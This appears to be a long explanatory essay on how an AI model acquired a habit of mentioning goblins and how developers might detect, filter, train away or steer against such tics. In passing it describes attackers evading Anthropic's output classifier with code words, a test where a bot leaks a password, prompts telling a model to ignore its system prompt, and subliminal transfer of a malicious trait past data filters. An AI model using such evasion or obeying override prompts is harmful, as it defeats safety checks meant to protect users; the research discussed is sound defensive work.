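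*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the system in three steps, the first of which replaces the input classifier with one that reads the answer together with the request. Attackers had been getting past the output classifier by having Claude use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals, which made the answer look innocent on its own. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the old system and 2 in 226,000 attempts on the new one. This is weak evidence of improvement, because a system no better than the old one would show two or fewer about one time in five. Still, a creature verifier needs to see the request even more than a weapons classifier does, because the word "goblin" doesn't show whether the user asked for one.

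Then they added a cascade, in which a classifier about a third the size of the main one read everything and passed on about 10% of the traffic. The small classifier accounted for about 77% of the total computation, so they next replaced it with a linear probe, a simple formula that computes a score from the model's internal activations, the numbers it produces anyway while it writes. For Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, they estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate model takes about 8 billion. The probe doesn't have to read the conversation separately, because the activations already reflect it. Building one requires access to the model's internals, so OpenAI could build one for GPT-5.5 but its customers could not.

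In the final system, the probe passed 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. Anthropic tried the system for a month on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, and it flagged 0.05% of requests. It used 3.5% as much compute as the old system. If the old system added 23.7% to compute, the new one adds roughly 0.8%, which is consistent with the estimate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.0 that *Exstill* attributes to Anthropic.

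Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but this overstates the improvement. The version of the old system in their own comparison refused 0.073%, and two of their intermediate versions refused less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The reduction in compute is more impressive.

With a false-positive rate of 0.05%, a verifier that read all of the invented traffic would raise about 500 false alarms instead of 4,985, and its precision would be 85%. A creature verifier probably could not match that rate, because ordinary conversations often mention pets, pests and monsters but almost never resemble instructions for a chemical weapon.

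### How good is a model at judging answers?

Anthropic's classifiers were trained on huge amounts of data. A general model that is simply asked about an answer does worse, at least in the tests in Watts and Sokol's *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (2026). They had several copies of a model vote on each answer, and if too few approved it, the system discarded it and generated a new one.

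In one test, GPT-4o-mini solved a maths problem, and a scripted user then insisted on a wrong answer. The researchers picked a case in which the model gave in and ended with a wrong answer 62 times out of 100. The judges were copies of GPT-4o-mini that saw only the problem and the final answer. A single judge approved 72.9% of the right answers and 20.6% of the wrong ones. Requiring four approvals from six judges reduced the share of wrong answers from 62% to 15.6%.

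The average compute needed per accepted answer, as a multiple of generating one without a check, is (1 + n × c) / A, where n is the number of judges, c is the compute for one judgement relative to one answer, and A is the share of answers that pass. With six judges, c = 0.293 and A = 42%, this is about 6.6, which matches what the researchers measured. Most of that compute came from the high failure rate and the six judges. For a tic that appears in 0.3% of answers, A is close to 1, so the added compute is little more than that of the check itself.

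In the other test, a customer service bot had to keep a password secret from a user who asked a trick question. The bot leaked it in 22% of answers without judges and 3.2% with judges. A single judge approved 18.4% of the leaks, but the system rejected only one good answer in more than a thousand attempts.

A creature verifier that missed 20% of tics would catch 1,600 of the 2,000 listed ones instead of 1,900, and with 150 false alarms its precision would still be 91%. If it also rejected 27% of the legitimate answers, as the maths judges did, its precision would drop to 66%. Those error rates come from small, outdated models and two cases chosen to be difficult. Recognising that an oven has nothing to do with goblins should be easier for a current model than checking the maths was for GPT-4o-mini, but a developer would still have to test the 5% assumed in the table.

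### When the verifier has the same habit

Extra judges help only if their mistakes are independent, and voting makes shared mistakes slightly worse. If each of six judges independently has a 20.6% chance of approving a bad answer, the chance that at least four approve it is about 2%. But if the answer contains a metaphor that the judges tend to favour, and each has a 90% chance of approving it, the vote lets it through 98% of the time.

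Watts and Sokol found in their own data that some bad answers win approval much more often than others. They calculated that if all bad answers were equally likely to be approved, spending an extra 3.8 times or so the cost of an answer would cut the maths failures by a factor of ten. Accounting for the uneven approval rates raised that figure to about 9.9 times. Their method also requires at least one good answer to win approval more often than any bad one.

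A verifier is likely to share the original model's mistake with creature words. OpenAI found that the reward signal behind the habit, itself an automatic judge, scored answers with creatures higher. A verifier from the same family of models may have learned from the same example answers as GPT-5.5 and may rate "filthy little goblins" as good writing.

In a related finding, Sharma and colleagues' classifiers did better when trained from a base model, which has only learned to predict text, than when trained from a finished assistant. The researchers think the assistant's training had given it its own idea of what counts as harmful, which interfered with the rule they were teaching. For OpenAI, a base model from before the Nerdy training would be a natural starting point for a goblin classifier. An outside developer could use a verifier from another company.

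A different method of checking can also help. Cunningham and colleagues compared the scores of their probe and their separate classifiers, and found that the probe's mistakes overlapped less with a classifier's than two classifiers' mistakes overlapped with each other. Averaging the probe and one classifier worked better than averaging two classifiers, even though the probe read the activations of the model it was guarding. The word list in a creature cascade offers a similar benefit, because it flags "goblin" however natural the metaphor sounds. The list can't make the verifier reject the metaphor, but a developer can easily measure how often the verifier misses tics by taking a few hundred flagged answers that people have labelled as tics and counting how many the verifier approves.

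## Where did the habit come from, and does cleaning the training stop it?

The habit came mainly from a reward signal that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's Nerdy personality, and it probably spread when OpenAI trained on text its own models had written. Removing the reward and the affected text should weaken the habit in later models, but OpenAI does not appear to have published figures showing whether it did. Experiments on other models suggest that a habit can survive the deletion of every training example that visibly contains it.

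### What the traffic showed

OpenAI's first count of creature words, in November 2025, gave no hint of the cause. OpenAI adds that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1. The useful clue came with GPT-5.4, when the company compared the personalities that users could choose. OpenAI's figures for "goblin" compare GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2:

| Personality | Change in mentions | As a multiple |
|---|---|---|
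| Nerdy | +3,881% | 40 times |
| Quirky | +737% | 8.4 times |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 times |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 times |
| Efficient and Professional | fell | below 1 |

The playful personalities had large increases and the businesslike ones had none. OpenAI argues that if "goblin" had simply become fashionable online, its use would have risen more evenly across personalities. That is a good reason to doubt that fashion was the main cause, but fashion could still explain why the models first used the word. Some commenters pointed out that a popular blog had called GPT-5 a "research goblin". Training can only reward a word that the model already writes occasionally, and OpenAI hasn't explained why its models favoured goblins over, say, dragons.

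Nerdy answers mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other answers. If that figure is for GPT-5.4, and if goblin mentions across the other personalities combined rose by as much as the table shows for Default, then Nerdy answers in GPT-5.2 mentioned goblins roughly 3 times as often as other answers (78 × 1.64 / 39.8). The ratio would then have grown from about 3 to about 78 in two versions, which suggests that something in the training between them widened the gap.

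Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of answers and 66.7% of goblin mentions. If OpenAI retired the personality and former Nerdy users then got answers like everyone else's, mentions would fall to 33.3/97.5, or 34%, of their earlier level without any change to the model's weights. The drop that OpenAI saw in GPT-5.4 Thinking in March is therefore weak evidence that the model itself had changed.

### The reward that favoured creatures

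Nerdy's system prompt asked for playful language but didn't mention creatures, and OpenAI thought the prompt only partly explained the habit. The company suspected that reinforcement learning was amplifying it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a task, a reward signal scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This happens many times, so a slight preference can compound. If each round multiplied the odds of a goblin by 1.02, the odds would double after 35 rounds. After 186 rounds they would be forty times as high, which is about the increase the table shows for Nerdy.

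OpenAI used Codex to compare answers that the model had written during this training. For each task, Codex compared the scores of answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the scores of answers that didn't. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

OpenAI gave neither the number of datasets nor the size of the difference. The smallest number of datasets that yields 76.2% is 21, with 16 in favour of creatures. If the signal favoured neither side, a result at least that lopsided in either direction would occur about one time in 40. Even 21 datasets would therefore be reasonable evidence that the signal favoured creatures, and the same percentage from more datasets would be much stronger evidence. A tiny bonus for goblins in most datasets would explain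 the habit less well than a large one.

The audit also can't show whether the signal rewarded the word "goblin" or the style around it. Answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways, and the signal was supposed to reward playfulness. A better test would change "little goblin" to "little nuisance" in the same answer and score both versions, but OpenAI doesn't report doing this. If the signal rewarded the style and the goblins only appeared alongside it, a new reward for playfulness could easily produce a different verbal tic.

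Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) attributes the rewards to high rankings from human evaluators. OpenAI's account mentions only a signal designed to encourage a personality, not human ratings. The model's habit of mentioning goblins is therefore not evidence that people liked them, and many of those who complained clearly didn't.

### How it spread beyond Nerdy

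OpenAI applied the reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt. But every personality runs on the same weights, so a change that makes goblins more likely under one prompt can make them more likely under others. To see whether this happened, the company tracked how often the model mentioned creatures during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases.

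The same relative increase can mean very different absolute increases. If the share of answers mentioning goblins rose from 1% to 10% with the Nerdy prompt and from 0.01% to 0.1% without it, both rates would have risen tenfold. Most users would not notice the second increase, though it would still add many goblins across millions of answers.

This is the best evidence that the habit spread from the Nerdy training, but it isn't fully consistent with the ChatGPT data. In training, the two rates rose almost together. In ChatGPT, mentions rose fortyfold with Nerdy, by 64% with Default, and not at all with Professional. OpenAI doesn't discuss the difference. Other personalities may have had their own rewards that discouraged such metaphors, or the tasks used in training may have differed from what people ask ChatGPT. The figures may also cover different periods, since OpenAI compared two released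 models for the ChatGPT figures and followed a training run for the others.

Most likely, the reward affected the whole model but had the most effect under prompts that resemble Nerdy's. That would explain why Quirky and Friendly come next in the table. OpenAI could test this by training the same model again without the Nerdy reward and comparing the two. It has not reported doing so, understandably, since training a large model is expensive. A shorter run from a saved copy of the weights would probably be enough, because the word is easy to count.

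### The feedback loop

Reinforcement learning may have started the spread, but OpenAI thinks that another kind of training helped it along. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. People write some of these, but models write many of them, because models are faster and cheaper. OpenAI describes a loop with five steps:

1. The training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a verbal tic.
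3. The tic appears more often in the model's rollouts, which are the answers it writes during reinforcement learning.
4. OpenAI uses some of the rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model writes the tic even more readily.

The fourth step separates the habit from its original setting. A rollout written under the Nerdy prompt may explain a database error very well but mention a goblin. Anyone choosing examples of good explanations might keep it. If it then enters the fine-tuning data without the Nerdy prompt, the model learns to mention goblins in ordinary answers about databases. OpenAI doesn't say whether it kept the prompt with such examples, but the loop would be much weaker if it did.

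OpenAI's evidence for this part of the explanation is that it searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples with creature words. This shows that the tic had reached the data, but not how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from it, because OpenAI hasn't said how many examples there were, how many of them earlier models had written, or what happened to the habit when the examples were gone.

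But GPT-5.5 is some evidence for the loop. It never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned creatures more than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. Its habit must have come from its training, and the fine-tuning data is the obvious candidate. GPT-5.5 may also have been trained with the Nerdy reward, since OpenAI removed that reward only after the training had begun.

### The repair, and why it missed GPT-5.5

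OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered training data that contained creature words. Both changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had already begun, so OpenAI added the instruction to Codex instead. Codex's instructions for earlier models had no such line, according to a Slashdot passage relaying Ars Technica. The passage takes this as a sign that the problem was new, but the habit was already well established in ChatGPT and may not have bothered anyone in Codex until GPT-5.5.

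The loop suggests that both changes were necessary. Suppose that a model repeats tics as often as they occur in its example answers, and that the reward then multiplies the rate. From one model to the next, the rate of a tic changes by a factor of

g × s × m

- g is the effect of the reward, which is 1 if there is none.
- s is the share of example answers that the previous model wrote.
- m is the share of answers with the tic that survive the filter.

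The next table starts from the invented traffic, in which 30 of every 10,000 answers contain a tic, 20 with a listed creature word and 10 with an unlisted one. The other assumptions, also made up, are that the reward doubles the tic rate (g = 2), the previous model wrote 80% of the examples, and the rest contain no tics. The filter deletes every example with a listed word.

| Change to the training | Next model | Second model | Third model |
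|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 77 | 123 |
| Filter the listed words | 16 | 26 | 41 |
| Remove the reward | 24 | 19 | 15 |
| Do both | 8 | 6 | 5 |

Using only the filter reduces tics in the next model, but the reward keeps reinforcing unlisted creatures, and by the third model tics about those creatures outnumber all the tics there were at the start. Removing only the reward makes the habit fade slowly, because each model still learns from the one before. Doing both works fastest, but the remaining tics all involve unlisted creatures, so a developer who counted only listed words would find none.

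In real training, a model that stops saying "goblin" may also say "imp" less, because the two words play the same part in a sentence, or it may say "imp" more as a replacement. OpenAI says the changes made goblins less likely to appear too often or in the wrong place, but gives no figures.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI's filter removed every example with a creature word or only those in which the word was a tic. OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate, which suggests that somebody checked how at least some of the words were used. If the filter did remove every such example, the damage was probably small. In the invented traffic, 50 of every 10,000 answers contain a listed word, so this would remove 0.5% of the examples. Users would not lose any answers, and the model would still have read about goblins in the huge body of ordinary text from which it first learned to write.

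Wrong deletions therefore do much less harm in training data than in finished answers. They can still do some, because a model that sees no good goblin stories during fine-tuning may learn that assistants avoid the subject. A developer can avoid this by checking whether the request mentions the creature and keeping the examples where it does. The same check improves a word filter.

### What OpenAI did not publish

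The biggest gap in the published data is the absolute rate, meaning how many answers in a million mentioned a goblin. The shares do allow an upper limit, assuming no answer mentions goblins more than once. If every Nerdy answer had mentioned one, every 100 answers overall would have included 2.5 mentions from Nerdy and 1.25 from the other answers, so 1.3% of the other answers would have mentioned a goblin. The true rate must have been far lower. If 1 in 20 Nerdy answers mentioned a goblin, the rate elsewhere would have been about 1 in 1,600.

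At that rate, a person who tries a few dozen prompts will almost certainly see no creature words. That may be why GPT-5.5 mentioned no goblins in *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, or the habit may be common only in other settings, such as long coding sessions. The missing rates would show which explanation is right.

OpenAI has also left out:

- how much higher the Nerdy reward scored answers with creatures,
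- whether it found other reward signals with the same preference,
- how many fine-tuning examples it removed.

With this information, other companies could judge whether to look for similar problems in their own training. The company does say that the investigation gave its researchers new tools for auditing a model's behaviour. These should help most with habits that a search can find, because a reward that made a model slightly too agreeable, or too prone to long answers, would leave no word like "goblin" to look for.

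### Models trained afterwards

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published creature-word rates for GPT-5.6 or any GPT-6 model. These are the models whose training could have benefited from the repair, so the most useful evidence on whether it worked is missing.

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, the model that had the habit, with updated versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna in ChatGPT, while Codex kept the July versions. The contents list of the update's system card, OpenAI's report on its tests of the models, covers disallowed content, attacks, health, factual errors and dangerous capabilities, but has no section on style or verbal tics. The card's short description of the training data mentions "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality", which might include filtering out creature words but reads like a general statement.

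OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a developer guide to its newest model family, warns that GPT-6 Astra "may use recurring phrases across sessions" and offers a prompt to reduce them. The prompt's list includes "it's worth noting", "importantly", "genuinely" and several sentence patterns, such as a question followed at once by its answer, but no creatures. If Astra called bugs goblins as often as GPT-5.5 did, the guide would probably mention it, so the omission is mild evidence that the repair worked. The list is also evidence that repairing one tic does nothing for the others. These words are common, and a developer can't filter out every training example containing "importantly" without losing a great deal of good text.

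The guide is for companies that build their own products on the models, and doesn't show what Codex tells the models. It is unclear whether Codex's instructions for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 keep the line about creatures. Anyone with Codex can check by changing the model's name in the first part of OpenAI's goblin-freeing command, running that part to print the instructions, and searching them for "goblins".

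Even then, the answer would be weak evidence about the model. OpenAI could leave the line in because nobody deleted it, or leave it out because the new model follows a general rule about tone. To learn whether the habit has gone, someone has to count creature words in answers written without the line. LMArena could do this for each new model, as it did for GPT-5.5.

### A liking for owls in lists of numbers

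The repair depends on the assumption that a habit is in the examples that show it. Cloud, Le and colleagues tested this assumption in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), with a fondness for owls in place of a fondness for goblins. Their main experiment had five steps:

1. They gave GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, a system prompt that told it to love owls. This was the teacher.
2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of numbers.
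3. They threw out every answer that was not a plain list of numbers, and kept 10,000 of the rest.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the student, on these lists.
5. They asked the student for its favourite animal, in one word, with the question phrased in 50 different ways.

The student answered "owl" about 12% of the time before the fine-tuning and more than 60% of the time afterwards, although the data contained no words. Lists from a teacher without the owl prompt had no such effect. The same kind of transfer occurred for other animals and for trees, and also when the teacher wrote computer code or worked through maths problems.

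They then tried a more serious trait, using a teacher model that had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code. They also deleted lists containing numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful answers to about 10% of ordinary questions, compared with none from the original model. This filtering, which is much like deleting examples with "goblin", didn't stop the student from picking up the trait.

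A student based on a different model from the teacher generally didn't pick up the preference. The main exception was the pair GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same weights. This suggests that the lists contain traces of how the teacher's weights had changed, which only a model with nearly the same weights can pick up, rather than a code for "owl" that any model could learn.

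Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why. A simplified version is short. Let the teacher and the student start from the same weights, and let d be the small change in weights that made the teacher like owls. For any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J·d, where J is a matrix that describes how the output responds to each weight. One small step of training the student to copy the teacher changes the student's weights by a·Jᵀ·J·d, where a is a small positive number and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

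d · (a·Jᵀ·J·d) = a·|J·d|²

A square is never negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. It usually moves slightly towards the teacher and picks up the teacher's preference for owls. If the two models start from different weights, the formula contains two different matrices and the result can have either sign.

The theorem helps explain the experiments, but it covers only one small step of fine-tuning. Real fine-tuning takes many steps, so the theorem doesn't predict how large the effect will be.

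### Does this apply to goblins?

The hidden route could apply to OpenAI's loop, because the model that writes the rollouts acts as a teacher and the model OpenAI trains on them acts as a student. If the teacher tends to mention goblins, a filter can delete the rollouts that mention them, but the others still come from the same model. A student with the same starting weights might pick up some of that tendency from ordinary explanations of database errors.

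That depends on whether GPT-5.5 and its successors start from the same weights as the models that wrote their examples, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed. If the company trained a new model from scratch, the hidden route should be closed, and only the visible mentions of goblins and similar creatures matter. If it continued training an existing model, the route is open, most clearly when a model is fine-tuned on its own rollouts.

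There are reasons to expect a small effect even then. In the owl experiment, every training example came from one teacher with one strong preference, whereas a company's fine-tuning data comes from many models, prompts and people. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues found that rewording the prompts or mixing data from several teachers was usually enough to suppress the transfer. They traced it to a small number of tokens at which teachers with different preferences would have written different things. The owl experiment also measured whether the student named the owl as its favourite animal when asked, and a student that does so won't necessarily bring up owls in unrelated answers.

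A more ordinary and more likely way for a habit to survive a word filter is through other versions of the same joke. If you delete every example with "goblin", the data still contains "tiny saboteur", "swamp creature" and bugs that hide in the walls, and a model trained on it learns to make the same joke with different characters.

Replacing the examples instead of sorting through them would solve both problems. Once OpenAI had a model trained without the Nerdy reward, that model could write new answers to the same requests, and these would contain neither the visible goblins nor the hidden traces of the old preference. Using examples from a model with a different origin would also prevent the hidden transfer, though that model will have its own verbal tics. Writing new examples takes more computing than deleting old ones, but fine-tuning sets are small compared with the text that a model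 reads first, so the extra computing should be manageable for a large company.

### Filtering the text a model reads first

Creature words also occur in the data for pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text from the web and books. OpenAI doesn't say in its account which stage its filter applied to. Word filters have worked poorly on pretraining data.

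The best-known example is C4, a collection of web text that Google built in 2019. To keep out pornography and abuse, its makers dropped every page containing any word from a public list of obscene words. For *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues rebuilt the collection without the list and grouped a sample of 100,000 excluded pages by topic. Only 31% of the pages were in largely sexual groups. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics. The list also removed 42% of the pages in African American English, compared with 6% of those in White-aligned English.

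The same rule would work worse for creature words, because they aren't obscene. It would drop folklore, fantasy novels, wildlife surveys, the manual for the Gremlin query language, and every discussion of internet trolls. It would remove long texts most often, since a single mention of a pigeon is enough to drop a whole book. It would also remove very few examples of the habit, because the habit came from training on rewards and example answers, and human writers use creature metaphors in moderation.

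Better filters exist. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text that could help someone build a biological weapon from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion weights. A list of terms picked out suspicious documents, and a trained classifier then checked those and decided which to remove, a two-step design that also suits a verifier. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for the whole training run. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tests, and resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the forbidden material.

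This is the strongest evidence that clean data can have a lasting effect, but it concerns what information a model has, and the problem with goblins is when the model mentions them. A developer wants a weapons-blind model to lack information about weapons, but a model with no information about goblins would be useless to the author of a fantasy game. The aim is a model that can write about goblins in detail but leaves them out of a bug report, and deleting text is a clumsy way to train that behavior.

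O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could still use the dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. The same is probably true of creature words. A model trained on examples without them can still pick up "goblin" from a user's joke or an old answer in the project's files, and then keep using it for the rest of the session.

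## Can a model be trained or steered against the topic?

In experiments on fiction, further training removed about nine in ten uses of listed phrases with little damage to the model's writing. Steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it runs, suppressed topics less well than a written instruction did in the same tests. None of these experiments targeted creature words, and most of the methods need access to the model's weights, so only OpenAI could try those on GPT-5.5.

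### Removing the cause or pushing against the habit

OpenAI removed the cause of the habit by dropping the reward for goblins and filtering its training data. This protects later models but doesn't fix a model that already has the habit. To fix such a model, a developer has to train it further to make unwanted creature words less likely.

Suppose a reward used in training has multiplied the odds of an out-of-place goblin by 40. Removing the reward doesn't lower those odds. Training or steering the model against goblins can lower them. Dividing the odds by 40 restores their original level, and dividing them by 400 brings them to a tenth of that level. The developer can't know the right strength in advance and has to find it by testing.

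Suppressing the topic also doesn't last if training continues under the reward that caused it. If each round of reinforcement learning under that reward multiplies the odds of a creature word by 1.02, it takes 117 rounds to undo a tenfold suppression.

### Preference training

In preference training, a model learns from pairs of answers to the same request, one marked better than the other. For a creature habit, it would work like this:

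1. Find an answer that contains a tic, such as "ovens are filthy little goblins".
2. Rewrite only the unwanted phrase, as in "ovens are filthy little things".
3. Mark the rewritten answer as the better one.
4. Adjust the weights so that the model favours the better answer more than it did before.

The two answers should differ only in the unwanted mention, because the model learns from every difference between them. If the rewritten answers are also shorter, it learns to write shorter answers.

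The most common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. For each pair, it minimises

L = −log σ(β × [log(p(w)/p₀(w)) − log(p(l)/p₀(l))])

- w is the better answer (the winner) and l the worse one (the loser).
- p is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and p₀ is the probability that a frozen copy from before the training gives it.
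- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.
- β controls how strongly the training holds the model close to the frozen copy.

The training makes the winner more likely relative to the loser than it was in the frozen copy. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the bracket grows.

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so when two versions of an answer are compared, everything before their first difference cancels out. In the oven example, the training acts only from the word after "little". The words after that one are the same in both versions, but their probabilities don't cancel exactly because they follow a different word.

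DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the probabilities of the two answers, so it also falls if "goblins" becomes much rarer and "things" slightly rarer. Paech and colleagues list this drop in the better answer's probability among DPO's known failures. Under a creature ban, the lost probability can go to a word in neither answer, such as "gremlins", which is another way to get substitutes.

The pairs also have to include cases where mentioning a creature is appropriate. If someone reports a bug in a game where goblins drop their gold twice, an answer that uses "goblins" should rank above one that uses "enemies". Without such pairs, the simplest rule that fits the data is never to mention creatures.

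OpenAI, quoted in Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*, warns that ordinary preference data can spread a rewarded verbal tic, just as fine-tuning examples can. If the preferred answer in a pair happens to mention a goblin, training on that pair also teaches the model to mention goblins.

### Changing a single token

Because everything before the first difference cancels out, a developer can train on only the token where the banned phrase begins. Paech and colleagues do this with final token preference optimisation (FTPO). Each time their backtracking sampler goes back to remove a phrase, it records training data: the text before the phrase, the token that began it and the alternatives that would also have fitted. For a story that begins "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token might be "Elara" and the alternatives "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

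The loss adds three parts, each computed on the tokens' scores (logits):

- The preference part raises the score of each alternative above that of the rejected token, and stops once the gap reaches a set margin.
- A second part lets the scores of these few tokens move freely by a set amount, and penalises the square of any further movement.
- A third part penalises the square of any movement in the scores of all other tokens.

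At the default margin of 2, each alternative is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the rejected token. With four alternatives, "Elara" would then have at most about a 3% chance of appearing at that point.

DPO has no such stopping point. With β = 0.1, the value Paech and colleagues used for DPO, the push on a pair is still more than half its initial strength after the odds have shifted by a factor of 22,000. With β = 0.5, it would be about 1% after the same shift.

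They trained Gemma 3 12B with both methods on the same pairs, using the three lists from their sampler test. GPT-5 again graded short pieces of writing, and another model graded stories of about 30,000 tokens.

| Training | Listed phrases removed | Writing quality | Long stories | Variety of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 phrases | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
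| FTPO, 4,000 phrases | 90% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 98 |
| FTPO, 8,000 phrases | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 phrases | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO, 4,000 phrases | 81% | 58.2 | 34.8 | 82 |
| DPO, 8,000 phrases | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

FTPO removed at least as many phrases as DPO and did much less damage to the writing. But we can learn little from this comparison about DPO as developers normally use it, on whole answers and with their own choice of β. When Paech and colleagues raised β to 1, DPO damaged the writing less, but suppression fell by 15.9%. Banning six creatures would also require far smaller changes to the model than banning thousands of phrases, so the gap between the methods might shrink.

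FTPO removed 89% of a 1,000-phrase list from Mistral Small but only 66% from Llama 3.3 70B. Llama deteriorated so easily under preference training that the researchers had to limit the changes to its final layer.

On the invented traffic, removing 90% of the listed tics gives the same 40% miss rate as backtracking with a soft ban, unless training also changes how often the model mentions unlisted creatures. Paech and colleagues report that their trained models, like the sampler, can still use a banned phrase when the prompt explicitly demands it, but an explicit demand is again the easy case.

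### Training a model to obey any ban

A developer can also train a model to follow the instruction "do not mention X", whatever X is. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) did this in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*. They had GPT-4 write about 2,500 pairs of rivals, such as Nike and Adidas. Another model then wrote conversations that drifted from the permitted topic to the forbidden one, criticised its own last reply and rewrote it to remove the forbidden topic. Each original reply and its rewrite formed a pair for DPO.

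The finished dataset had 162,000 conversations in 29 subject areas. The test used rivals that were not in the training data, so the model could not pass by learning to avoid particular names. The table shows how often each model mentioned the forbidden topic.

| Model | No instruction | Told to avoid the topic |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes 7B, after the training | 34% | 17% |
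| OpenHermes 13B | 34% | 34% |
| OpenHermes 13B, after the training | 34% | 15% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

The rates are high because the researchers designed the conversations to lead to the forbidden topic, and in some the user asks about it directly. Without an instruction to avoid the topic, the trained models mentioned it as often as before training. This is useful for a creature ban because someone writing a goblin game could use the same model without the ban, and it would still mention goblins as often as before.

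Without special training, GPT-4 did as well as the trained 13B model, so this kind of training mainly helps models that are bad at following instructions. GPT-5.5 probably isn't one of them. The Codex line requires banning a whole category and banning several things at once, both of which Castricato and colleagues left for later work.

Small models still broke many bans in later experiments by Rana, who suggests checking the output afterwards when the model strongly favours the forbidden word.

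A ban trained into a model's weights is harder to inspect than a written one. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) describes a model trained to leave certain ingredients out of its recipes. After supervised fine-tuning, 93.7% of the recipes complied fully, and after reinforcement learning, 96% did. But the trained models were worse than the original at reporting the constraint, especially when the reward ignored context. Anyone can read the line about goblins in Codex's instructions. If OpenAI had trained the ban into GPT-5.5 instead, asking the model about it might not have revealed it, and the company's command for lifting the ban could not have removed it.

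### Steering the model while it runs

Steering doesn't change the weights. A concept such as "goblins" often corresponds roughly to a direction in the activations of one of the model's layers, and steering adds a multiple of this direction:

h ← h + α × v

Here h is the list of activations, v is the direction and α is the strength. A positive α makes the model write more about the concept and a negative α makes it write less. Another version removes only the part of h that already points towards the concept:

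h ← h − max(h·v, 0) / |v|² × v

This leaves h unchanged when the text has nothing to do with goblins.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained such directions with a preference objective, using 72 pairs of answers per concept, and applied them with a negative strength to suppress the concept. For comparison, they gave the same models a written instruction to avoid it. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 separately for avoiding the concept, following the request and reading fluently, and the researchers combined the three scores.

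The written instruction scored higher than steering on every model. The scores were 1.30 against 1.04 on Gemma 3 12B and 1.26 against 1.03 on the 27B version. The gap was usually larger on the older Gemma 2 models, where steering scored as low as 0.83, against 1.43 for the instruction.

These scores are a poor guide for a creature ban because the test prompts pushed the model towards the concept. A high score therefore partly means that the model withheld something the prompt had called for, which with goblins would often be a false removal. The experiment doesn't measure how often steering removes a goblin nobody asked for or how often it removes one from a fantasy story, and a developer needs to know both.

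Steering did better than a written instruction when users tried to override the ban. With prompts that told the model to ignore its system prompt, the instruction scored 0.43 on Gemma 3 12B and 0.28 on the 27B version, while steering scored 0.87 and 0.73. Users rarely attack a goblin ban, but another of these tests resembles a long Codex session that already contains ten stray mentions of goblins. The researchers filled the prompt with earlier questions and answers that broke the rule, and steering held up much better than an instruction at the start as the examples accumulated. An instruction placed after the user's message did about as well as steering in that test, and it is much easier to add.

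*Don't Say It!* also tested steering, using the word game Taboo. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into parts that often match recognisable concepts. They found the part most active for each forbidden word, averaged these parts and pushed Gemma 3 4B away from the result. With steering, 55.7% of the model's descriptions followed the rules, compared with 34.0% with no ban and 91.2% with a written ban.

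The steered descriptions made the word easier to guess, though. When Gemma judged them, the right word was among its ten most likely guesses 21.1% of the time, compared with 11.3% for descriptions written under an instruction. The researchers think the steered model kept ideas related to the forbidden words. Rule-breaking may also explain part of the difference, since nearly half of the steered descriptions broke the rules and forbidden words are strong clues.

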